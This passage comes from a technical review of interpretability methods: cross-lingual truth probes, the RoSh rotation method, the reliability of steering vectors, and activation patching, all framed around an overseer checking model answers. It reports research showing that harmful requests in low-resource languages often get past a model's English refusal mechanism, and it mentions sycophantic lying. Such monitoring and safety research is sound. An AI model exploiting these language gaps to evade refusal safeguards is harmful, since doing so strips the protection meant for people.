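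All eight models did better in English than in the other languages on average. The gap was largest for the two smallest models. Llama-3B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing.

To find out whether the models lacked the information or failed to use it, Ahmad and colleagues fitted linear probes separately in each language. They fitted the probes on 750 labelled claims and tested them on the other 750. They kept all translations of a claim in the same half, so that no test claim appeared in training in another language. For Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe scored 0.871, while the model's own verdict scored 0.523. The averages over all eight models are below, with differences calculated before rounding.

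| | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Lost between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

By this measure, 0.026 of the gap is information that the models don't encode outside English, and 0.021 is information that they encode but don't use in their answers. This split depends on the probe, since a nonlinear one might find more encoded information. The last row also shows that the models lose some information between the middle layers and the verdict even in English.

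Each probe learned from labels in its own language, so the probes' success doesn't show that truth has the same direction in every language. The model's read-out is a better test because it applies the same weights in every language. In this experiment, it behaves like a probe that works well in English and less well in other languages.

### Rotating one language onto another

Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the model's internal states in other languages are arranged much like the English ones, but rotated and shifted. Their method, RoSh (rotation and shift), realigns them with the English ones while the model runs, without changing its weights.

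The method needs claims in both languages. Let each row of a matrix A be the state for an Arabic claim, minus the average Arabic state. Let the same row of B be the state for the English version of that claim, minus the average English state. RoSh looks for

the orthogonal matrix R that makes ‖AR − B‖ as small as possible

An orthogonal matrix changes no lengths or angles. It can only rotate the states or reflect them as in a mirror. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so R is the rotation that brings the Arabic states as close as possible to their English partners. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966:

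AᵀB = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The first line is the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as an orthogonal matrix, a stretch along separate axes (Σ) and another orthogonal matrix. The solution leaves out the stretch. The correction at a chosen layer is then

new state = (Arabic state − Arabic average) R + English average

Here is a two-dimensional version of the paper's own example. The read-out uses only the first number in a state.

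| Claim | English state | Arabic state | Arabic state minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) |
| True 2 | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) |
| False 1 | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) |
| False 2 | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) |

In English, the true claims score 2 and the false ones −2. In Arabic, the true claims score 4 and 6, and so do the false ones, so the read-out is no better than guessing, even though the second number separates them perfectly. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), doesn't help, because the first numbers are then −1 and 1 for both kinds of claim. The formula gives a quarter turn that changes (x, y) into (y, −x). It takes (−1, 2) to (2, 1), which is the matching English state, and also takes the other three Arabic states to their English counterparts. The English average is (0, 0), so it doesn't need to be added back.

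The example also shows why each Arabic claim must be paired with the right English one. If True 1 in Arabic were wrongly paired with False 2 in English, True 2 with False 1, and so on, the best rotation would be the opposite quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x) and takes (−1, 2) to (−2, −1). The four Arabic states would still land exactly on the four English ones, but every verdict would be wrong.

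Choosing which layers to correct requires truth labels, although the formulas themselves do not. For each language, Ahmad and colleagues tried the correction at every second or third layer, kept the layer that most improved the AUROC on labelled claims, and repeated the search with that correction in place until they had three layers. A translated claim keeps its label, so no new labelling is needed if the English claims are already labelled. However, this requires translations, and many low-resource languages have few.

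### How much the rotation recovered

On claims not used for fitting, RoSh raised the average non-English AUROC from 0.823 to 0.859. The gap to English shrank from 0.046 to 0.011, and on average RoSh closed 75% of each model's gap. AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.841 for Arabic on Llama-3B, and from 0.646 to 0.896 for Portuguese on Mistral-7B. Of the 56 combinations of model and language, 51 improved, and none fell by more than 0.005.

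The percentage of the gap closed makes some small gains look large. Qwen-32B closed its whole gap by this measure, but that gap was only 0.006, and its average outside English rose from 0.879 to 0.889. Some large gaps hardly changed, such as Arabic on DeepSeek-67B, where the score went from 0.642 to 0.658.

RoSh closed more of the gap than the 0.021 that Ahmad and colleagues attribute to the read-out. A rotation can't add information to a state, so the corrected models must be making better use of what was already there. After the correction, the non-English verdicts fell short of the probes by 0.051, compared with 0.066 in English, so the method also recovered something that the models fail to use in English. This may be partly because RoSh's layers were selected by their accuracy on labelled claims, which was not done for English.

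Eleven control experiments tested whether any change of similar size would have worked. In these, the unaltered models averaged 0.820 and the full method 0.853. Rotation alone gave 0.844, and shifting alone 0.834. A random rotation lowered the score to 0.658. When the researchers paired each claim with a random English one before fitting, it fell to 0.621. (They had dropped an earlier version of the method, which added a single steering vector for each language, because it failed this test on four of six models.)

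A map that could stretch the states as well as rotate them scored 0.786, which is worse than leaving the states unmapped. It had only 750 pairs to learn from, in a space of at least 3,072 dimensions. It deletes any part of a new state that lies outside the directions covered by those pairs. That part was at most 1.7% of a state, so distortion within the covered directions probably lowered the score more.

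*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) also finds that a plain rotation can beat more flexible maps. It compares models trained separately, each on a single language. The closest state in the other model belonged to a sentence's translation 0.2% of the time before alignment and 88.7% of the time after a single rotation. More flexible maps brought the states closer together on average, but the closest state belonged to the right translation less often. Training on several languages at once therefore can't explain why the models' states are arranged similarly. But the test measures whether sentences match in meaning, and models of two languages could pass it while representing truth differently.

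An overseer could in principle use the same rotation to apply an English probe to Arabic states, but Ahmad and colleagues tested only the model's own read-out, with one prompt and one-word answers. None of their eight languages is among the least represented online.

### No easy translation of a hard question

If difficulty also only rotated and shifted the states, an overseer could rotate and shift the states of hard questions back and use her existing probe on them. To fit this transformation, she would need to know which easy state corresponds to which hard one. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) mentions that such correspondences can come from paired examples, a small starting dictionary, or a matching worked out from the data alone.

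The main obstacle is getting paired examples. Translating a claim changes only its language, and a translator doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. But no simple program means the same as a million lines of complicated code. To pair a hard claim with an easy one of the same truth value, somebody must already know the hard answer, or at least know that the claims are either both true or both false. Either way, the hard claim has a label, so the overseer could fit a probe on it directly.

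Researchers can build such pairs for experiments because they have labels, which they can withhold later. They could pair statements about two cities with statements about five that have the same truth value, then test whether the resulting rotation also works for ten. The five-city probe of Poulis and colleagues worked fairly well, so the model's representations of five-city statements contain a truth signal that a rotation could align. But a translated claim shares its cities and its relation with the original, which gives the fit thousands of details to match. Pairs that share only their truth value and general form would constrain the rotation much less.

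Finding the matching from the data alone means lining up the two sets of states by their overall shape. In the example with four claims, two opposite rotations each match the states perfectly, but one of them swaps true and false. An overseer without labels could not tell which rotation she had found.

The shift is easier to carry over, because it needs only the average state of the easy cases and that of the hard ones. For a linear probe, it is equivalent to moving the threshold, so it could correct the third failure but not the second. It also assumes that about the same share of the easy and hard cases are true. This assumption fails for the school science questions that Johnston and colleagues examined, where nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones false. Matching the two averages would move the false statements to where the true ones were, and a probe that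 had correctly rejected the false statements would accept most of them.

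## Steering vectors outside the cases they were made from

A steering vector that doesn't suit a case changes what the model does. A probe with the wrong threshold misclassifies some cases without changing the model's behaviour, and an overseer can correct the threshold later. Steering also has stricter requirements than probing, which works if internal states differ along the direction, while steering works only if moving the states along it makes the later layers produce the intended behaviour.

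### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

If a model records a property without using it, which *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls an epiphenomenal representation, adding the probe's direction changes nothing. Even when the model does use the property, the best direction for reading it may be the wrong one to add. Suppose a property raises the first number in a state by 2, while the length of the text shifts both numbers by the same amount, up or down. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of length and leaves only the property. But adding (1, −1) to a state also lowers the second number, and later layers may react as if the length had changed. The better vector to add is (1, 0), the direction of the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker give the general relation:

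best linear probe = Σ⁻¹ × (difference in means)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states within each class. Multiplying by its inverse turns the probe away from directions in which states vary for unrelated reasons.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. Their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while their median steering effect rose by 118% in Gemma models, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers a model that has received conflicting formatting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the two sets of states worked poorly and led to refusals and repetition.

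A model can also use a direction for more than one thing. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines medical errors that a probe can detect but a fixed steering vector doesn't correct. Erasing the direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using it. The paper suggests that the direction is entangled with the computation the model needs for the task.

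Steering can also work when a read-out fails to find the answer in the model's intermediate states. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector made a Llama model name the right capital for 88% of countries. When the experimenters applied the model's own read-out to its intermediate states, the right capital was among the ten most likely words only 5.6% of the time. A trained probe might have found it more often.

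### Fitting the strength

Steering changes an internal state h to h + a·v, where v is the steering vector and a is the strength. The right strength depends on the length of v, the layer, the model and the behaviour. It also depends on the states before steering, which may differ between easy and hard cases.

Suppose a model refuses a request when the first number in its state is above 0, and the steering vector is (2, 0). In the source cases, the harmful requests that the model wrongly answers are at −1 and the harmless ones are at −4, so any strength between 0.5 and 2 makes the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. In the target cases, harmful requests are at −5 and harmless ones at −6, so the strength must be between 2.5 and 3. No single strength works for both. At a strength of 1, the model still answers the harmful target requests, and at 2.75 it refuses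 harmless source requests.

Braun's (2025) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that very large steering strengths also make the output incoherent, because they push states outside the range that later layers received in training.

Researchers normally choose a steering vector's strength by trial and error. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tries five strengths on 200 instructions, then tests the best one on 800 others. This is sound if the new instructions resemble the 200. To choose a strength for hard questions this way, someone would have to judge whether the steered answers were better.

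### Steering under changed prompts

The main early evidence that steering can be unreliable comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made vectors for 40 datasets and tested them on two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the datasets are about a model's attitudes or personality, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

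For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the log-probability of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope steerability. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

The average slope can be positive even when steering fails on many questions. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1, but steering moves half the answers the wrong way. In several of the datasets, almost half the questions moved the wrong way. In later tests on 36 of these behaviours, Braun found that about a third of all questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

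Part of the variation came from the form of the answers. In one dataset, steering worked better when the desired answer was option B, and in another when it was option A. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training pairs, so balancing them doesn't remove this problem.

To test whether the vectors transferred, the researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions tended to remain easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the Llama model and 0.69 for the Qwen model. But steerability was lower on average with the instructions, and some vectors that had worked well did much worse.

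Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the correlation between transfer and the difference in behaviour was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. Even a weak relationship is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

A vector's failure on new cases may not be a failure of transfer at all. Tan and colleagues therefore use a ratio:

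relative steerability = (slope with the borrowed vector) / (slope with a vector made from the target cases)

If both slopes are near zero, the behaviour is hard to steer there with any vector of this kind, and the ratio is mostly noise. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes such a case. Its vectors are meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a hint in the prompt. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vectors made from any of the datasets worked on GPQA, so the effect depended mainly on which dataset was being steered.

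### Agreement and separation

Two properties of the training pairs help to predict whether a vector will work. Agreement measures whether the individual differences point the same way. If dᵢ is the difference between the two states in pair i, and v is the average of all the differences, then

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

Separation measures how far apart the states with and without the behaviour lie along v, relative to their spread:

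d′ = |mean with − mean without| / √(½ (variance with + variance without))

Both can differ between training sets that give exactly the same steering vector. Here are two sets with two pairs each.

| Set | State without the behaviour | State with it | Difference | Cosine with (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 0.97 |
| A | (−1, 0) | (3, −1) | (4, −1) | 0.97 |
| B | (−5, 0) | (5, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
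| B | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 |

The average difference is (4, 0) in both sets, so the two means are 4 apart along this direction. The variances along it are 1 in set A and 9 in set B, so d′ is 4 in A and 4/3 in B. Agreement is 0.97 in set A and 0 in set B.

Adding the vector to set A's states without the behaviour gives (1, 0) and (3, 0), which are close to the states with the behaviour. In set B, (−5, 0) should move to (5, 0) but only reaches (−1, 0), while (1, 0) should move to (−1, 0) but moves to (5, 0). The vector doesn't show that these states need different shifts because it contains only the average shift.

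Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, first reported that both measures predict steering success. Across 36 datasets and one Llama 2 model, datasets with higher agreement and higher separation tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Braun's thesis also compares the length of the individual differences with that of the steering vector, which indicates how much cancels out when the differences are averaged. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

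In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. They measure separation over the whole state instead of along one line:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of v)² / (total variance with + total variance without)

In the example, this ratio is 16/3 ≈ 5.3 for set A and 16/18 ≈ 0.9 for set B. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, while agreement's ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. With all the models pooled, the ratio's correlation was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability (0.76²). Each observation was one combination of a dataset and a layer, so differences between layers alone could have produced this result. But the correlation was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the layer.

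They also built artificial states that combined a known true direction with many irrelevant ones. Both measures had rank correlations of about 0.9 with how well the average difference recovered the true direction. This would explain why the measures predict steering, if real models also represent these behaviours along single directions.

High agreement does not guarantee reliable steering, however. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with an instruction or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The instructions and examples made the individual differences agree more, probably because they added the same component to every pair, but steering became no more reliable. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours than for choosing between prompts.

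Braun concludes that a single constant shift is too simple for some behaviours. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* gives some evidence that this does not explain every steering failure. On a group of tasks that included a cipher, the best vector made from averages or similar summaries scored at most 0.43, while constant shifts trained for each task, one per layer, scored 0.78 to 0.99. On those tasks, the problem was the method used to find the vector. But training a shift requires examples of the right behaviour, which an overseer may not have for hard cases.

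### Similar cases or shifted ones

Neither measure has been shown to predict success on shifted cases. Braun and colleagues tested their vectors on new questions from the same dataset, and so did Bhattarai and Alhanai. The most we can do is combine their results with the finding by Tan and colleagues that success on similar cases correlates with success under changed prompts, but this is weak evidence. Even if the two correlations, 0.76 and 0.69, came from the same data, the correlation between separation and success on shifted cases could be anywhere from about 0.06 to nearly 1. Tan and colleagues also tested added instructions, not harder questions.

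If set A in the toy example contained only easy cases and the hard cases looked like set B, an overseer would measure an agreement of 0.97 on set A and have no warning that the vector moves some hard cases the wrong way. To measure agreement on the hard cases, she would need to know which state in each pair has the property. She would need gold labels to know this for truth, but for a behaviour such as refusal she could build the pairs without knowing the answer to any hard question.

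### Refusal vectors in other languages

Refusal also makes transfer easier to observe, because anyone who reads the language can see whether the model refused. A refusal vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Earlier work reported that these vectors transfer well between languages, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language it included. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

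The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model complied with before and after Ivanova added the English refusal vector. The last column gives the silhouette score, which measures how well the states for harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters. English scores 0.356, where a score near 0 means the clusters overlap and 1 would mean they are perfectly distinct.

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Silhouette score |
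|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.065 |

The vector almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian. It prevented more harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik because there were more to prevent, but the model still complied with over 40% of the requests in those languages, too many for the vector to be a reliable safeguard.

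The results fit the idea that steering works better where the two sets of states are well separated, this time measured in the target language, but three languages are too few to establish that. Ivanova may also have used the wrong layer. The vector came from layer 30, where the Bashkir refusal direction was almost at right angles to the English one. Those two directions were most similar at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions were most similar at around layers 20 to 25.

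Adding the vector at greater strength might have reduced compliance further, but it might also have made the model refuse harmless requests. Ivanova did not test harmless requests with the vector added, and a vector that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. The requests were also machine translations, checked by someone who knew related languages but was not a native speaker of these three.

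In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at the internal states without steering. They used Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected translations of harmful requests and also rewrote them to suit local usage. For each language, the researchers took the average difference between harmful and harmless requests and calculated how much of the English difference it contained:

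retained share = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The dots stand for the calculation that gives a probe's score. If the English difference is (4, 0) and the other is (1, 3), the retained share is 4/16, or 25%.

At layer 16, the retained share was below 10% in nearly every combination of model and language, and in several it was negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. Part of the loss there came from the angle between the Swahili and English differences, which had a cosine of 0.46. The rest came from length, since the Swahili difference must have been about 59% (0.27/0.46) as long as the English one. Rewriting the requests for local usage changed the direction little, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the literal and localised versions within each language.

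Oppong and colleagues conclude that harmful requests in these languages mostly fail to reach the model's English safety mechanism. Their measurements are consistent with this but can't prove it. In one Mistral model, an English probe gave harmful Swahili requests relatively high scores, even though the Swahili difference pointed slightly away from the English one. Amharic words also break into many tokens, which may distort the model's internal states before it judges harm.

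Adding the English vector may still work when the retained share is low. The share describes where requests lie before steering, while the effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to the added vector. In Ivanova's experiment, the English vector roughly halved compliance in Bashkir even though the English and Bashkir directions were almost unrelated at that layer.

### What to keep and what to refit

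A steering vector is worth trying on new cases if it worked reliably on the old ones, its training pairs gave similar directions, and people can tell from the output whether it is working. Its strength needs refitting even if the direction is right. Using the English vector in Bashkir would require testing its strength again on both harmful and harmless requests, and comparing several layers. If no strength or layer works, the next step is to make a vector from target cases or, where paired translations exist, to realign the states with a rotation. If a vector made from target cases also fails, the problem isn't the transfer from old cases to new ones.

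Comparisons must also account for how the model behaves without steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) applies vectors made in English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each language, it measures the change from the unsteered model and reports it as a proportion of the English effect. It keeps the steering strength fixed, so a low proportion could mean either that the direction doesn't work in that language or that it needs a different strength there.

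On hard questions, nobody can choose a truth vector's strength by checking the answers. Sadeghi and Becker set the strength without labels, so that each vector changes the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences by the same small amount, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. An overseer could use this rule to avoid steering far too strongly. But they point out that vectors that disturb neutral text equally may disturb a particular task by different amounts. The rule also can't show whether the steered answers are any truer. The choice of direction is also uncertain, since a general truth direction steered worse than specific ones even on ordinary factual questions. For hard questions, an overseer has more reason to use a truth direction as a probe than to steer with it, because a probe's mistakes don't change the model's answers.

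## What patched states show about hard questions

Patching can show whether a model that answers a question wrongly has still computed what it needs to answer correctly. This tests the first premise of the argument for reuse more directly than a steering vector can. Patching can also show whether a state from one question helps the model answer another, which an overseer would need it to do if she could check only the first question.

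### Right answers from failed reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) looked for such states in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen working on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama solves 84.6% of the problems when it writes out its reasoning first and 8.7% when told to give only the final number. For Qwen, the figures are 89.2% and 19.8%.

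The researchers ran each problem both with written reasoning and with an immediate answer. They saved the internal state at every token of the reasoning, in every second layer, and inserted these states one at a time into the immediate-answer run. Each saved state replaced the state at the end of the prompt in the same layer, and the model then continued writing from there.

At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. Llama's written reasoning failed on 211 of the 1,319 problems, and patches led to the correct answer on all but six of those. In one of them, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. Llama turned 145% into 0.145 and answered 229. When the researchers patched in the state at the word "find" from this failed reasoning at layer 13, Llama gave the correct answer, 490.

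### What the 99% leaves out

These percentages count a problem as solved if any patch works, and there are a great many patches. Llama's reasoning on these problems runs to about 170 tokens, so with 16 layers there are about 2,700 patches per problem. Suppose each one had a chance of only 1 in 1,000 of producing the right number, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds would be

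1 − 0.999^2700 ≈ 0.93

Real patches aren't independent, and they succeeded far more often than this, but some successes may still be luck. In one published example, James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12. A patch made Llama write just "12", which is the correct price in dollars but also a number in the question.

An overseer would also have to know which patched answer to trust. On the problems that Llama's reasoning got wrong, about 13% of patches worked on average, so she would have a few hundred right answers among more than two thousand wrong ones. She would need the gold label to pick out a right one, unless a vote among the patched answers could find it. That might work if the wrong answers rarely agreed with each other, but Mehrafarin and colleagues report no such test.

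She could instead fix the position and layer in advance. The best single combination, early in the reasoning, recovered 80% of the problems when Llama had room to write a long answer. That is less than the 84.6% Llama solves with ordinary reasoning, even though the researchers chose the combination using the same problems.

To check that the content of the states mattered, they took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still gave the correct answer, so most of the successes depended on the content. But this control doesn't show how much of the 99.5% would remain with random vectors. The successful patches averaged about 650 per problem, and a fifth of that is about 130, so random vectors might also produce at least one right answer on many of the problems.

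A random vector may work because it disrupts the instruction to answer at once, so the model starts to reason in writing. When a patch made Llama write out full reasoning, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when Llama gave only a final answer. States from early in the reasoning were the most likely to prompt written reasoning. So a successful state need not contain the answer; it may only start the calculation that leads to it. A successful patch is therefore good evidence that the model can solve the problem, but weaker evidence for cases like the diamond example, where the predictor has already worked out what happened and only has to report it.

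### A direction for each question

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic, film recommendations and sarcasm. They patched states from the written reasoning as before, in three late layers, and used gold labels to sort them into helpful states, which led to the correct answer, and unhelpful ones, which did not. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were helpful. For each question, they then computed

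direction = (mean of the helpful states) − ½ × (mean of the unhelpful states)

and rotated the state at the end of the direct-answer prompt until it pointed along this direction, without changing its length. For example, if the helpful mean is (4, 1) and the unhelpful mean is (4, −1), the direction is (2, 1.5). A state of (5, 0) then becomes (4, 3), which also has length 5. An ordinary difference in means would give (0, 2) and lose the first number, which both kinds of state share. The ½ keeps part of it, and with it some of the content of that particular question.

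The table shows the average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the mean of its unhelpful states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

With a separate direction for each question, Llama did better than with written reasoning and wrote about a tenth as much. It also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both when answering immediately and when reasoning in writing.

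But the 85% doesn't show how well the method would work on questions without labels. The researchers used each question's gold answer to sort its states into helpful and unhelpful ones, then tested the resulting direction on the same question, so the direction can contain the answer itself. On a true-or-false question, the helpful states are those that make the model say the correct word, and their mean may point towards that word. The results on a task that asks whether logical expressions are true fit this explanation. Llama's accuracy rose from 58% to 100% with each question's own direction and fell to 7% with the mean of the unhelpful states.

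This would also explain why the average direction for a task doesn't help. Suppose the first number in a direction stands for the answer and the second for something that helps on every question. Questions whose answer is "True" have the direction (3, 1), and those whose answer is "False" have (−3, 1). With equal numbers of each, the average is (0, 1), which keeps what the questions share but loses the answer. On the logical expressions, Llama scored 54% with the average direction, slightly less than when it answered immediately.

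The average added more than ten percentage points on only two tasks, both arithmetic. It raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step sums. The questions in these tasks have different answers, but they all require intermediate steps, and the shared part of the directions may make the model write those steps out. Asking the model to reason in writing has the same effect and gives higher accuracy, 85% on GSM8K and 66% on multi-step sums.

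The average direction was tested on the questions it came from, which is the easiest possible test. In 465 of 600 pairings on Qwen, another task's average direction made the model less accurate than answering at once, by 18 percentage points on average. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone, which would have made the method usable without a gold label. The predicted directions did no better than answering at once. Single steering vectors have been similarly unreliable on other behaviours.

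### Recognising a helpful state in another task

Helpful states have something in common. Linear probes trained to tell them from unhelpful ones had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen on new questions from the same task. On other tasks, the scores fell to 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen when the type of reasoning was the same, and to 0.65 and 0.62 when it was different.

This transfer is weak but consistent, with the probes beating chance in 587 of 600 pairings for each model. States from early in the reasoning are helpful more often, so a probe could score above chance just by recognising a state's position. Control probes trained only on position scored 0.52 on other tasks with Llama. For Llama, transfer was weakest between arithmetic and the other types, with scores of 0.55 to 0.63 in either direction.

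The probe for helpful states therefore transfers weakly from one task to another, and the direction that corrects answers doesn't transfer at all, except for whatever gets a model to write out its steps. An overseer could use tasks she can check to guess which states would help on a task she can't. But she couldn't build the correcting direction for that task, because she would need to know which states actually help on the question. The probe also predicts the effect of a patch rather than whether the model's answer is true.

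### The same concept in another language

Averaging works much better when the cases share the needed content. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, had Llama 2 translate single words. One prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and another was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers patched the state from the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

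In the early layers, the patch changed nothing, and the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From about layer 12, the model gave the Italian word for "lemon", and from about layer 17, the Italian word for "book". So the state at the end of the prompt contains the output language before it contains the concept. Patching the states at the word being translated instead changed the concept but not the language, and the model gave the Chinese word for "book".

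Dumas and colleagues then averaged the states for "book" from prompts with five different pairs of languages. The average made the correct translation more likely, though it should have been a useless mixture if the model represented the concept differently in each language. The same happened in several other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. All five prompts are about a book, so averaging keeps the concept and cancels much of what is specific to each language. The questions in a reasoning task have different answers, so averaging over them can cancel the information needed to answer each one. The concepts were also very simple, as Dumas and colleagues acknowledge, and translating "book" is no harder than translating "lemon".

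Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on multiple-choice questions about short passages, available in many languages. They picked questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another, then patched the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one. At layer 17, this gave 71% accuracy. Patching in a state from a different question gave 26%, and the average successful state gave 24%, both close to chance for four options.

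The patched run usually gave the same answer as the successful run, so the patch probably delivered a finished answer. This shows that the model can use a state computed in one language when working in another, but not that the failing run also had the answer. In translation, the same team found that a state from an unrelated sentence, or the average state, was enough to switch the output to English, so the effect did not depend on the content.

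A shared shift can still recover some of the accuracy lost between languages. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) compares successful reasoning in a reference language with failures on the same questions in four low-resource languages. Adding a direction built from the features that differed closed 25–33% of the accuracy gap, so the models could do some of the reasoning they had failed at before. This fits the earlier finding that, outside English, probes recover more than the models' own verdicts do.

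### Information that does not reach the answer

Patching between two versions of the same model can show why its answer doesn't reflect information it represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) patched between base models and versions that developers had trained further, using negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes fitted on negated statements separated true from false perfectly, but the models' own answers had AUROCs of only about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised these to 0.99 and 1, while the probes stayed perfect.

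Laubrock then ran the base and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts and swapped internal states between them. Halfway through the network, inserting the fine-tuned model's states at the positions after the statement fully repaired the base model's answers. The states at the statement itself had no such effect in Apertus at that depth, but in OLMo 2 they accounted for 82% of the repair a few layers earlier. Fine-tuning had therefore changed both how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement and how it uses that representation.

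Fine-tuning also improved transfer from simpler statements. In both base models, probes fitted on plain statements about cities ranked the negated ones backwards, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. In the fine-tuned versions, new probes fitted on the same plain statements scored about 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 0.98 for Apertus. But in the Llama models that Ying and colleagues tested, further training worsened transfer to sycophantic lying.

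Further training can also make a model use the wrong information. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. The model's answers became accurate on newspaper articles from another source (AUROC about 0.94) and on textbook summaries (0.84). On short chat messages, their AUROC fell to about 0.34, which is worse than guessing, although a probe fitted on chat messages could still distinguish those written by people from those written by AI.

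The signs that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news suggest the wrong answer in these chats. A probe fitted on news in the original base model also ranked the chats backwards, and the fine-tuned model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores. Correct labels on familiar cases had taught the model to answer from a feature that was misleading on unfamiliar ones. A probe that learns familiarity instead of truth fails in the same way, but here the failure affects the model's own answers.

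### From easy questions to harder ones

No study appears to have patched states from easy questions into harder ones. In the closest work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used simple word problems and a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters. They patched the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions, from a run with written reasoning into one without it. The patch moved the model's output towards what it gives after reasoning even when the two runs were on different problems, though less than when the problem was the same. Random activations did not have this effect. But the source problems were no easier than the targets, and what transferred may just have been a general tendency to reason.

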